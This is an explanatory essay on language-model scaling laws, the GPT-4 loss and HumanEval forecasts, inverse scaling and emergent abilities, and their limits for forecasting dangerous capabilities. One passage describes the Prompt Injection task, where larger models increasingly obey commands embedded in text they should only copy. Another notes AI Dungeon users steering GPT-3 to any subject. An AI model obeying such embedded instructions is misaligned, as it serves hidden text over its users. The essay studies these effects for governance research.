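# Predictable Training Loss, Unpredictable Capabilities, and What AI Governance Can Rest On

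## What a scaling law predicts and why regulators care

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Before an expensive training run, its developer can estimate the finished model's average prediction error with a scaling law, a formula fitted to smaller runs that relates this error to computation, model size or data. These formulas have held over several orders of magnitude. Some developers and regulators have concluded from them that dangerous capabilities (abilities that could enable severe harm, such as expert hacking or help with biological weapons) can be foreseen too. Whether that follows depends largely on what the error measures.

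### Training loss and perplexity

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Training adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numerical weights, to raise the probability of the token that comes next in the text. If the model gave that token probability $p$, its error at that position is $-\ln p$. This error is 0 when $p$ is 1, 0.69 when $p$ is 1/2, and 1.39 when $p$ is 1/4. Training loss, also called cross-entropy loss, is the average of these errors over a large body of text, so lower is better.

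Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy loss, so log-perplexity and the loss are the same number. If a model gave the two tokens of a text probabilities of one half and one quarter, the loss is 1.04 and the perplexity is $e^{1.04}$, or about 2.8. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely options.

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, published actual loss values. He put GPT-4 at about 0.91 (a perplexity of about 2.5) and a much later model at about 0.76 (a perplexity of about 2.1). The typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gave to the correct token therefore rose from about 40% to about 47%. Pachocki says OpenAI began to get groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics when it moved to the 0.76 model, even though the gain in probability looks modest.

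A loss figure means little unless we know what text it was measured on and which tokeniser (the program that cuts text into tokens) was used. OpenAI measured these values on its own internal codebase, and predicting code is different from predicting novels or web pages. David Manheim pointed out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (2026) that Anthropic, a rival developer, cuts text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. If two equally good models each accumulate an error of 1.2 per word, the one that uses one token per word reports a loss of 1.2, and the one that uses 1.5 tokens per word reports 0.8. Comparing models within one developer's series, on the same dataset and with the same tokeniser, is much safer than comparing models from different developers.

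### The formula

In its simplest form the scaling law is

$$L(C) = aC^{-b} + c$$

where $L$ is the loss and $C$ is the training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training uses. The constant $c$ is the floor. Text is partly unpredictable even to an ideal predictor, since a writer could often have continued in several ways, and no amount of compute removes that part of the error. The remainder, $aC^{-b}$, is the part that more compute can reduce. The constant $a$ sets how large it is to begin with and the exponent $b$ how fast it shrinks.

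Subtracting the floor and taking logarithms of both sides gives

$$\log(L - c) = \log a - b \log C$$

which is the equation of a straight line with slope $-b$. Every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the reducible loss by the same factor. With the floor left in, the line bends. The invented numbers below have a floor of 0.5 and a reducible loss that falls by a fifth with each tenfold increase.

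| Compute (relative) | Reducible loss, $L - c$ | Total loss, $L$ | Fall in total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.50 | |
| 10 | 0.80 | 1.30 | 13.3% |
| 100 | 0.64 | 1.14 | 12.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.51 | 1.01 | 11.2% |

Drawing a straight line through the first two values of the total loss would give too low a forecast for the larger runs. To avoid this error, researchers need a value for $c$, which they can't observe directly and have to estimate from the same runs as $a$ and $b$. Pachocki lists this unknown floor among the weaknesses of loss as a measure, and he expects smaller reductions in loss to accompany larger gains in intelligence near the floor.

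### Kaplan and Hoffmann

The modern form of these laws dates from January 2020, when *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) reported on a large set of training runs, most of them by researchers at OpenAI. The models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and the datasets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. Loss fell as a power law in model size, data and compute, as long as neither of the other two was a bottleneck. The exponents were small, so doubling the parameters reduced the loss by 5%, and using ten times the compute (with an exponent of 0.050) reduced it by about 11%. The shape of the network, such as its depth relative to its width, hardly mattered. Loss on other kinds of text, such as books and Wikipedia, was higher by a roughly constant amount but fell in step with loss on the kind of text used in training.

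Kaplan and colleagues fitted their scaling laws without a minimum loss. They saw no levelling off in their data, but knew it had to come because language is never fully predictable. They also found that two of their equations contradicted each other at a scale far above anything they had trained. Past about a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten, the compute law predicted a lower loss than the available data could support, so the formula would have to fail somewhere around that point.

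The paper advised putting most of a compute budget into larger models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, connects that advice with the building of very large models such as GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of 2020. Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) corrected the advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters and concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. The earlier paper's training runs had used one fixed learning-rate schedule (the plan for gradually shrinking the adjustments made during training), which made short runs look worse than they needed to be. Many of the earlier models were also very small, and Hoffmann and colleagues found that the loss curve bends slightly with scale, so projections from tiny models differ from those based on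 larger ones.

Their fitted formula includes a floor:

$$L(N, D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. Training compute $C$ is roughly $6ND$. If a developer splits the compute budget optimally between $N$ and $D$, both fractions shrink at the same rate, and the formula reduces to $L(C) = aC^{-b} + c$, with $c = 1.69$ and $b$ of about 0.15. Ten times the compute then removes about 30% of the reducible loss, $aC^{-b}$.

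To test the correction, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, while Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula predicts a loss of about 1.94 for Chinchilla and 1.99 for Gopher, a difference of about 3%. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. That gap in scores seems less surprising after subtracting the irreducible loss, because Chinchilla's reducible loss is about 19% lower than Gopher's.

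The constants are less certain than their reported precision suggests. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated in three ways how fast the best model size grows with compute and got exponents of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. Their interval for the last was 0.454 to 0.455, which excludes the estimates from their other two methods. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, reconstructed part of their data to re-examine such intervals. It also remains unclear why cross-entropy falls as a power law at all, according to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025). The law is an observed pattern that has held wherever researchers have looked, which is good evidence that it will hold for the next larger model but weaker evidence that it will hold for one a thousand times larger.

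### What happens after the loss is known

Scaling laws of this kind describe pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict text. Several things then change what the model can do without lowering its pretraining loss any further. One is post-training, in which the developer trains the model again, for instance by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. Another is inference compute, the computation the finished model uses while answering. A model that works through a problem at length can solve more than one that answers at once. A third is elicitation, the prompting, tools and further training that people use to bring out what a model can do. An evaluator who does this badly will report too low a score.

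These additions are large. Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, drastically raises capability without changing the loss. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz examined OpenAI's published curve and found little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. He concluded that OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. He notes that this reading may be flawed because OpenAI changed its tokeniser during that period and the published curve may not correct for it. But if he is even roughly right, a perfect forecast of pretraining loss in 2023 would not have predicted most of the capabilities OpenAI's models gained over the next two and a half years.

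A model's capabilities also differ from its behaviour. A capability is something the model can do when someone sets it up to succeed, while behaviour is what it does in ordinary use, given a particular prompt and situation. A model may be able to write working attack code but almost never do so, or it may do so in some unusual setting that nobody tried. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Anthropic, treats both capabilities and behaviour as hard to predict. Whole areas of competence can stay unknown until someone supplies the right input, and outputs are difficult to predict even for a fixed model and task. In one of the paper's examples, players of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, found that the right inputs could get it to discuss any subject they liked.

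Loss is a poor guide to a model's behaviour. Hoffmann and colleagues drew 25,000 unprompted samples from Chinchilla and compared them with Gopher's, using an automatic toxicity score. Chinchilla averaged 0.087 and Gopher 0.081, a difference they considered negligible, although Chinchilla predicted text much better. Ganguli and colleagues warn that toxicity can also grow with scale. Both can be true, since prompts and settings differ, and in neither case could anyone predict the tendency from the loss.

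### The chain of inference

To get from a compute budget to a forecast of harm, a developer or regulator has to take four steps.

1. **From compute to loss.** The fitted curve must keep its shape beyond the largest run in the fit, for the data and the network design that the developer will really use.
2. **From loss to task score.** A given loss must go with a given score on a downstream task, meaning a specific job such as coding or arithmetic, after allowing for post-training and inference compute.
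3. **From task score to dangerous capability.** The task must measure the ability that would do the damage, and the testers must elicit it about as well as a determined attacker would.
4. **From dangerous capability to harm.** Someone with access, or the model itself in the course of its work, must use the ability in a way that existing defences fail to stop, and the forecaster must be able to say how likely that is.

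The first step, predicting loss, has the best evidence, including OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's final loss. OpenAI made it from much smaller models shortly after the training run had started, without using the run's partial results. The second step, predicting capabilities from loss, is less reliable. Ganguli and colleagues say that loss correlates only loosely with performance across many tasks, and they compare this to weather, where a seasonal average is easier to predict than a given day. Any single task is a tiny part of what the model predicts, so its score can jump while the overall loss hardly changes (GPT-3's arithmetic is the usual example). A task's score can also fall. On MMLU, Chinchilla beat Gopher in 51 of the 57 subjects but did worse in four, including formal logic and college mathematics. Kaplan and colleagues warned in 2020 that smooth improvement in loss "may hide seemingly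 qualitative changes in capability".

Scaling research is of little help with the last two steps, because they depend on test design, attackers and the state of defences, none of which appears in the formula.

### Why a forecast before training is worth having

The case for forecasting is that it can give regulators more lead time than testing finished models. Lead time is the interval between a warning that a capability is coming and its arrival, and safeguards take time to build. A developer that expects a model to be good at hacking may need stronger security for the file of trained parameters, filters that catch dangerous requests, and staff who can run the relevant tests. The operators of hospitals and power grids may need to repair software. If the first warning comes from testing the finished model, all of this work starts late.

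Once a model's parameters exist, a thief can copy them, and if the developer publishes them, nobody can recall the copies. Rules on deployment come too late for a stolen model, but delaying training until security is good enough can still prevent the theft. The quality of available forecasts also affects what a court can fairly expect of a developer because, as *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) points out, legal responsibility for damage commonly depends on whether the risk was foreseeable.

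Suppose a regulator knew that a capability appears at a certain loss, but knew the reducible part of that loss only to within a factor of 1.2. With the exponent of 0.15 from Hoffmann and colleagues' fit, the corresponding range in compute is a factor of about 3.3, because the curve is so shallow that even a small reduction in loss takes much more compute. This example is generous, since it assumes that the capability is tied to the loss at all.

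Developers need much less from a scaling law than regulators do. Ganguli and colleagues observe that predictable loss makes large training runs a safer investment, since a bigger model will very probably be better on average at many things. That average improvement is enough to justify the spending, but a regulator has to know about particular abilities, especially the few that could do serious harm.

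## GPT-4: a training loss forecast before the run

The best-known forecast of a large model's training loss appears in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Citing competition and safety, OpenAI withheld the model's size, its training compute and the makeup of its data, so outsiders can't reproduce the result.

Developers usually improve a network's training settings by trying several and comparing the results, which is too expensive for a run as large as GPT-4's. OpenAI therefore built a training system meant to behave predictably from small models to large ones, and it used the forecast to check that the system did. A final loss well above the forecast would have suggested that something had gone wrong in the run.

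### How OpenAI forecast the loss

OpenAI trained a series of smaller models with the same methods as GPT-4. None of them used more than 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. It then fitted a scaling law with a floor:

$$L(C) = aC^{b} + c$$

This is the formula from the previous section, except that the exponent $b$ now includes the minus sign. The forecast is the value of the fitted curve at GPT-4's compute.

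OpenAI measured loss on a large amount of text from its internal codebase. This text was not in the training set, so no model could do well by memorising it. OpenAI chose loss because it tends to be less noisy than other measures when models differ greatly in compute.

Strictly speaking, the forecast came shortly after the run had started, not before it.

The example below illustrates such an extrapolation with invented numbers. A developer trains three small models, each with ten times the compute of the one before, and wants to predict the loss of a target model with 10,000 times the compute of the largest.

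| Compute (target = 1) | Loss | Reducible loss, $L - c$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000,000 | 3.00 | 2.50 |
| 1/100,000 | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| 1/10,000 | 2.10 | 1.60 |
| 1 (forecast) | 1.16 | 0.66 |

The loss falls by 0.50 and then by 0.40, so each fall is 0.8 times the previous one. If that continued forever, the falls would add up to $0.50/(1 - 0.8) = 2.50$, which puts the floor at $3.00 - 2.50 = 0.50$. The largest small model has a reducible loss of 1.60, and the target is four tenfold steps beyond it, so the target's reducible loss should be $1.60 \times 0.8^4$, or 0.66. Adding the floor back gives a forecast of 1.16.

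Small measurement errors can change the forecast a lot over this distance. If the third model's loss had been 2.11 instead of 2.10, the same calculation would put the floor at 0.73 and the forecast at 1.24. Ignoring the floor and drawing a straight line through the first and third models on logarithmic axes would give a forecast of 1.03. Real fits are less fragile because they use more runs, but extrapolating by a factor of 10,000 is still a demanding test.

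OpenAI says that its scaling law predicted GPT-4's final loss "with high accuracy". It supports this with a plot in which GPT-4 lies close to the fitted line, but it doesn't give the predicted loss, the actual loss or the percentage error. The percentage error matters because loss changes slowly with compute. In the invented example, a 1% error in loss is equivalent to misjudging the compute by about 20%, and a 5% error to misjudging it by more than a factor of two.

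OpenAI also published the forecast and the outcome together, after the model was finished. It would have had less reason to publish a forecast that was badly wrong, so this single success is weaker evidence than a forecast that outsiders could have read before the training run.

### The coding forecast

Few people can say what a loss of 1.16 would mean in practice, so OpenAI also tried to predict something easier to interpret. It chose HumanEval, a set of problems that each ask for a short function in the Python programming language. A model attempts each problem many times, and its pass rate is the share of attempts that work. OpenAI found that the results roughly followed a power law:

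$$-E_P[\log(\text{pass rate}(C))] = \alpha C^{-k}$$

The left-hand side is the average, over a set of problems $P$, of the negative logarithm of the pass rate. A perfect pass rate gives 0 and a low one gives a large number. The constants $\alpha$ and $k$ are positive, so the average shrinks as compute grows. In another invented example, a model solves one problem in 50% of attempts and another in 2%. The two values, 0.69 and 3.91, average 2.30, which corresponds to a typical (geometric mean) pass rate of 10%. The ordinary average would be 26%. This measure closely resembles training loss, which also averages the negative logarithm of a probability of success, and the resemblance may partly explain why the measure changes smoothly.

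The logarithm of zero is undefined, and estimating a very low pass rate takes an enormous number of attempts. OpenAI therefore restricted the fit to problems that every model in the comparison solved at least once in a large number of attempts. This is a sensible statistical choice, but it excludes the cases that matter most for safety. If no small model can solve a problem, the method can't predict when a larger one will. OpenAI hypothesised that the power law holds for all the problems, including those too hard to measure, but the forecast didn't test this.

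OpenAI based the coding forecast on small models that used up to 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six buckets by how well smaller models did on them. It registered its predictions before GPT-4's training finished, using only information available before training began.

OpenAI plots the result for the third-easiest bucket and calls the predictions there "very accurate". It says the predictions for the other five buckets were almost as good, the main exception being that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. OpenAI doesn't explain the miss or say how large it was. One possible reason is that tiny differences in pass rate look large on this scale when nearly every attempt succeeds. A model that passes 97% of the time instead of a predicted 99% has about three times the predicted $-\log(\text{pass rate})$, although few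 users would notice. The formula also lacks a floor, so it would predict too high a pass rate if a few problems had unclear instructions or faulty tests.

OpenAI reports having forecast the average log pass rate within each bucket, not the overall share of HumanEval problems solved. GPT-4 solved 67.0% of the problems, compared with 48.1% for its predecessor, GPT-3.5.

### Hindsight Neglect and inverse scaling

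OpenAI acknowledged that some capabilities remained hard to predict, and gave a task called Hindsight Neglect as its example. The model must judge whether someone was right to take a bet. In one question, David takes a bet with a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, and he wins. His expected result was a loss of $46.70, so taking the bet was a mistake even though he won.

The difficulty comes from the ten solved examples that precede the question. Their answers are all correct, but every good bet in them happened to win and every bad bet happened to lose. A model could therefore learn to judge a bet either by its expected value or by how it turned out, and only the first rule gives the right answer about David.

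The task came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for tasks on which language models get worse as they get larger and their training loss improves. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) describe the contest in *Inverse Scaling*. They received 99 submissions, tested them on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, and awarded prizes to 11. People found the winning tasks easy. On Hindsight Neglect, human workers agreed with the intended answer in every case they checked.

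Small models guessed roughly at random on Hindsight Neglect, and larger ones fell below chance at around $10^{22}$ operations of training compute. Accuracy declined across three sizes of GPT-3 and again with GPT-3.5. Extending that trend would have predicted an even lower score for GPT-4, but it scored 100%. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that models become able to pick up the misleading pattern before they become able to work out what the question really means.

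Size alone may not have caused the reversal. McKenzie and colleagues question whether GPT-4 belongs in the same series as its predecessors, and they could not tell whether the version OpenAI tested had been post-trained with human feedback. But a forecaster faces the same problem, because each new model differs from the last in more than compute.

Google's PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model trained with about five times the compute of the largest model in the contest, gave similar results. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) found that, with PaLM included, performance on six of the 11 prize-winning tasks fell with scale and then began to improve. Performance improved throughout on one task and kept getting worse on the other four. Adding a single worked example to the prompt made performance on those four level off or begin to improve, so even the direction of a trend can depend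 on how the tester asks the question. McKenzie and colleagues are less impressed by the recoveries, because the larger PaLM models still did worse than the small ones on three of the six tasks.

Some trends didn't recover. In Memo Trap, a model has to end a well-known phrase with an unusual word, and GPT-4 did worse on it than every GPT-3 model. In Prompt Injection, which is closer to a security problem, the model must copy out a sentence and ignore any command inside it. In every series of models, performance improved up to about $10^{21}$ operations of training compute and then got worse, apparently because the larger models were better at following instructions, including those they were supposed to ignore. Anyone who tested only the smaller models would have thought the problem was going away.

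These tasks show that scores on a task can fall, rise or change direction while loss steadily improves. They are not evidence of large harms. The organisers awarded only third prizes, partly because many of the tasks didn't demonstrate serious enough real-world consequences.

### How far the forecasts go towards harm

GPT-4 supports the first step of the chain of inference, from compute to loss, though OpenAI didn't quantify the forecast's error. It only partly supports the second step, from loss to scores. The coding forecast went directly from compute to pass rate, so it shows that developers can predict some scores from smaller models, but not that a given loss implies a given score. It also covered only coding, and only problems that weaker models could already solve sometimes.

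OpenAI found that GPT-4 did about equally well on multiple-choice exam questions before and after training with human feedback, which made it easier to connect the pretraining run to the finished model's scores than it would be for later reasoning models. Even so, the report describes no advance forecast for its most famous result, a simulated bar exam on which GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers and GPT-3.5 around the bottom 10%.

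OpenAI did not forecast the third step, from task score to dangerous capability, or the fourth, from capability to harm. Writing a short function is much easier than breaking into a computer network, and GPT-4's other results show that HumanEval scores are a poor guide even to harder programming. GPT-4 solved only 3 of 45 hard problems from the practice site Leetcode, and its rating on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, was below the 5th percentile. OpenAI looked for dangerous abilities by having experts try to misuse the model itself.

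OpenAI made modest claims about how such predictions could help safety. It wrote that having a sense of a model's capabilities before training "can improve decisions around alignment, safety, and deployment", and said it had predicted "some aspects" of GPT-4's performance. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was blunter in March 2023. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the true extent of what GPT-4 could do, and that nobody therefore knew the full range of possible misuse.

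### The plan to register predictions

For future models, OpenAI said it planned to "register performance predictions across various capabilities before large model training begins", and it hoped this would become a common goal in the field. Public registration would have dealt with the main weakness of the GPT-4 forecasts, since anyone could have compared the predictions, including the failed ones, with the results.

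OpenAI does not appear to have published any such predictions since. In February 2025 it released GPT-4.5, another attempt to improve its models by scaling up pretraining. The *GPT-4.5 System Card* described the release as a research preview and said "we're still exploring its capabilities". When OpenAI released its loss values in November 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is known for warning that advanced AI could cause human extinction, responded that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss (quoted by Mowshowitz).

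That seems right for dangerous capabilities, since no developer appears to have publicly registered a forecast of one before a large training run, but it is too sweeping for ordinary test scores. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), for instance, registered predictions of benchmark scores and checked them against models that developers released later, with reasonable success.

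The closest thing to OpenAI's plan comes from Marin, a project at Open Athena that publishes its code, experiments and training logs. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the team used 300 times less compute than a 25-billion-parameter model's training run to forecast its final loss, and the registered forecast was within 0.2% of the result. The same process also forecasts scores on HumanEval and other benchmarks. Hall's (2026) *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* reports that the loss of a later model with 129 billion parameters was within 1% of the registered forecast. These forecasts extrapolate less far than OpenAI's did, but a prediction registered in advance with a stated error is better evidence for the first step than a plot published afterwards.

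Marin's largest run, of a 535-billion-parameter model, began in August 2026. The team posted its predicted loss on the code-sharing site GitHub. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) also announced a public prediction for Paloma, a benchmark that measures how well a model predicts text from many sources. Paloma, too, measures loss rather than any dangerous ability. In early September, Hall wrote that the run was matching the team's predictions so far. Pretraining finished on 5 November, according to Dial's *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (2026). During the run, the team changed the mixture of training data and lengthened the passages the model reads at once. Both changes can affect the loss, so the accuracy of a forecast made from smaller runs depends on its assumptions about such decisions.

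Researchers have also registered forecasts of when an ability will appear, but only in very small models. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) draws on 466 training runs that show grokking, in which a network that has memorised its training examples suddenly learns the general rule behind them. The method raised no false alarms in 18 other runs where the researchers deliberately prevented the ability from developing, but with so few runs, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as about 15%. One group of indicators that had looked spectacular at first failed its registered test, and calibration fitted under one set of training conditions didn't carry over to another. To forecast a frontier model's abilities from small models, a developer would need calibration that holds across much larger differences.

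## GPT-3's arithmetic: capabilities that appeared abruptly while loss fell smoothly

OpenAI's coding forecast for GPT-4 covered only problems that smaller models could already solve occasionally. GPT-3's arithmetic is an example of an ability that such a forecast can miss. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and tested them on arithmetic. The small models almost never got three-digit addition right, while the largest usually did. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, reports a "significant jump" between the second-largest model and the largest. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a forecast of these scores, so there is no forecast error to measure, but the smaller models' public scores would have given a forecaster very little evidence for predicting the largest model's score.

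### Three abrupt improvements

Ganguli and colleagues put this case beside two others. All three are shares of correct answers or working programs.

| Task | Models | Smaller models | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition | GPT-3 | Under 1% below 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion | 80% at 175 billion |
| MMLU exam questions | Gopher | Under 30% below 6 billion | 60% at 280 billion |
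| Writing short programs | Google language models | 6% at 68 billion | 13% at 138 billion |

Someone who had seen only the GPT-3 models below 6 billion parameters would have predicted that the largest would score near zero on three-digit addition. Seeing the 13-billion-parameter model score 8% would have told them that the ability had begun to develop, but not whether the next model would score 20% or 80%. Accuracy rose tenfold between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, while loss changed much less. Kaplan and colleagues had found that doubling the parameters reduces loss by about 5%, so this increase in size should have reduced it by a little under a fifth.

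Some of the abruptness comes from how few models were trained. OpenAI trained no GPT-3 model between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, a gap of about 14 times in training compute. The Gopher series has an even wider gap, with over 40 times the compute separating its 7.1-billion-parameter model from the next one up. The smaller model scored about as well as guessing on MMLU (25%, since each question has four options). Accuracy may have jumped at one point in that gap or climbed steadily across it, and nobody can tell which from these models. A regulator would face the same problem, because developers rarely train a full series of models just below the size of their largest.

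The programming example is less open to this objection, since the two models differ in size by a factor of only two. It is also the smallest jump. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2021), the source of these figures, also measured the share of problems that a model solved in at least one attempt. That share grew steadily with the logarithm of model size and was much easier to predict than the share of all attempts that succeeded. The steadier measure is probably more relevant to misuse, because an attacker who can check the results needs only one success.

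Ganguli and colleagues call their examples, which include adding numbers and answering exam questions, "relatively anodyne". They worry that harmful abilities could appear in the same way, in which case tests on smaller models would not detect them. The examples count against the second step of the chain of inference, from loss to task score, but they are not evidence about how any dangerous capability develops.

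### How smooth loss can hide sudden skills

A single task can count for very little in the average loss. Suppose, as an invented example, that one token in a million is the answer to a three-digit sum. A model that can't add gives the right token a probability of 1 in 1,000, which is a loss of 6.9 on that token. A model that can add has a loss near zero there. Learning to add then lowers the average loss by 0.0000069. For a model with Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.94, that is a change of about 0.0004%. Marin's unusually accurate registered forecast for its 25-billion-parameter model had an error over 500 times larger. So a developer could predict the loss almost perfectly and still not know whether the finished model could add.

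This explains why a jump can go unnoticed in the loss, but not why the loss follows a power law. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed a single explanation for both. They suppose that prediction depends on a long list of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. A model either has a quantum or lacks it. Training picks up the most useful ones first, and their usefulness falls off as a power law, so that the $k$-th quantum matters for a share of tokens

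$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. In the simplest version, each token depends on one quantum. Its loss is $b$ if the model lacks that quantum and a lower value $a$ if the model has it. After a model has learned the first $n$ quanta, its average loss is

$$L_n = a + (b-a)\sum_{k>n} p_k$$

The sum is the share of text that still depends on something the model hasn't learned. It shrinks roughly in proportion to $n^{-\alpha}$, which gives a power law with a floor of $a$.

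In a small version with $\alpha = 1$, $a = 0.5$ and $b = 2.5$, the first quantum matters for 61% of tokens, the second for 15% and the tenth for 0.6%.

| Quanta learned | Share of tokens needing an unlearned quantum | Average loss | Loss on tokens that need the tenth quantum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.2% | 1.28 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 24.0% | 0.98 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 13.5% | 0.77 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 7.1% | 0.64 | 2.5 |
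| 16 | 3.7% | 0.57 | 0.5 |
| 32 | 1.9% | 0.54 | 0.5 |

Each doubling removes a little under half of the reducible loss, so the average follows a smooth curve that a forecaster could extend with some confidence. On tokens that need the tenth quantum, the typical probability of the right token stays at 8% until the model learns that quantum, then jumps to 61%. The same step lowers the average loss from 0.628 to 0.616. With thousands of quanta instead of 32, the individual steps in the average loss would be too small to see.

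Michaud and colleagues assume that every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, so a model ten times larger holds ten times as many quanta. They also assume that a model must encounter a quantum some minimum number of times in its training data before learning it. In the example above, the fiftieth quantum is 25 times rarer than the tenth, so it would need 25 times as much text.

In principle, this offers a way to forecast abilities. Michaud and colleagues suggest estimating how often a skill would help predict the training text, and using that to work out when a language model will acquire it. Nobody has a reliable way to make such an estimate for a skill like expert hacking, which would surely draw on many quanta. Michaud and colleagues also model quanta as independent, although they say that some probably depend on others.

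They first tested the idea on an artificial task with skills they knew were separate. A small network received a string of 100 bits and a marker for one of 500 subtasks, and had to work out whether three particular bits added up to an odd or even number. Each subtask used a different set of three bits, and some subtasks came up far more often than others. The networks learned individual subtasks abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss followed a power law.

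The evidence from real language models is mixed. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on about 10 million tokens in Pythia, a series of open models. On some tokens, the loss dropped at one particular model size. More typically, it fell at several sizes, which fits the theory only if most tokens depend on many quanta at once. They had only one training run at each size, so some of the sharp drops could be noise. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns comes in discrete pieces, and they accept that a gradual process might explain the data more simply. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) still called it unclear how best to reconcile sudden capabilities with smooth scaling laws. The quantization model does show that the two are compatible, so accurate forecasts of loss are no evidence against sudden jumps in capability.

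An ability can also improve for some time before test scores show it. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) describes asking GPT-3 models of various sizes to name the first and second presidents of the United States. The smallest gave no significant probability to the right names. Larger ones favoured George Washington for both questions, and only the largest got both right. Yet the loss on the correct answers fell smoothly as model size increased, across the whole range. Some researchers go further and argue that most apparent jumps result from how tests are scored, as the next section discusses.

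### Abilities that nobody has asked for

Everything so far assumes that someone has chosen a task and tested models of several sizes on it. But people can ask a language model for anything, which Ganguli and colleagues describe as a second source of surprise. If nobody has tried a task, there is no curve to extrapolate, even if the ability grew smoothly.

AI Dungeon is one example. Its developer fine-tuned GPT-3 on fantasy role-play, but the model kept its other abilities, and players got it to discuss any subject. An evaluation of AI Dungeon as a fantasy game would have missed nearly everything players could do with it.

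In a more serious case, Ganguli and colleagues tried to use language models to predict which criminal defendants would reoffend. They chose the task because they believe nobody should use language models for it, and their models had no special training for it. The data came from records of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. The news organisation ProPublica had used the same records to investigate COMPAS, a commercial program that scores defendants by their risk of reoffending.

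The prompt gave seven facts about a defendant, including age, sex, the current charge and the number of earlier convictions, and asked whether the person would commit another crime within two years. The wording followed an earlier experiment with human volunteers. Before each question, the researchers supplied 50 solved examples, less than 1% of the data, and they took the model's answer from the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No". They ran the test with and without the defendant's race.

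Accuracy rose with model size and reached 63% for the largest model, which had 52 billion parameters. COMPAS, which uses 137 facts about each defendant, reached 66%. Including race in the prompt made no significant difference to accuracy, but it changed how often the model wrongly predicted that Black defendants would reoffend, relative to white defendants. For the largest model, the rate of these errors for Black defendants was 1.5 times the rate for white defendants without race in the prompt and 2.21 times with it. For COMPAS, it was 1.92 times. The model made fewer of these errors than COMPAS for both groups.

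Neither system was accurate enough to rely on, and Ganguli and colleagues warn that the dataset has measurement errors and that other definitions of fairness could give different results. The result matters for forecasting because the developer of a general text predictor had also, without trying to, built something almost as accurate as a specialised commercial product. Discovering this took only a few lines of text and 50 examples. The improvement with size was fairly gradual, so a forecaster who had thought of the task could perhaps have predicted it, but nobody can list all such tasks in advance.

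### The list of emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues popularized the term "emergent ability" in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They call an ability emergent if it "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". In practice, they looked for tasks on which models below some size did no better than guessing and larger models did substantially better. They conclude that no one could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models.

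That conclusion concerns only one way of forecasting. In *Emergence*, a review of the idea across the sciences, the physicist Ross McKenzie (2025) defines emergent properties by their novelty and holds that nobody has shown unpredictability to be either a necessary or a sufficient sign of them. Some other measurement on small models might still give a warning. Wei and colleagues looked for one in six tasks and found that the loss on the correct answers was already improving while the scores were still near chance, but they could not use that improvement to predict the model size at which the scores would rise.

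"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" lists 23 entries in its main table. Some are tasks, such as three-digit addition, and others are techniques that help only large models. For example, writing out intermediate steps improved a Google model's answers to mathematical word problems only when the model had at least about 68 billion parameters. The number of entries slightly overstates the variety because MMLU appears three times, for different models, but one entry covers "Many BIG-Bench tasks".

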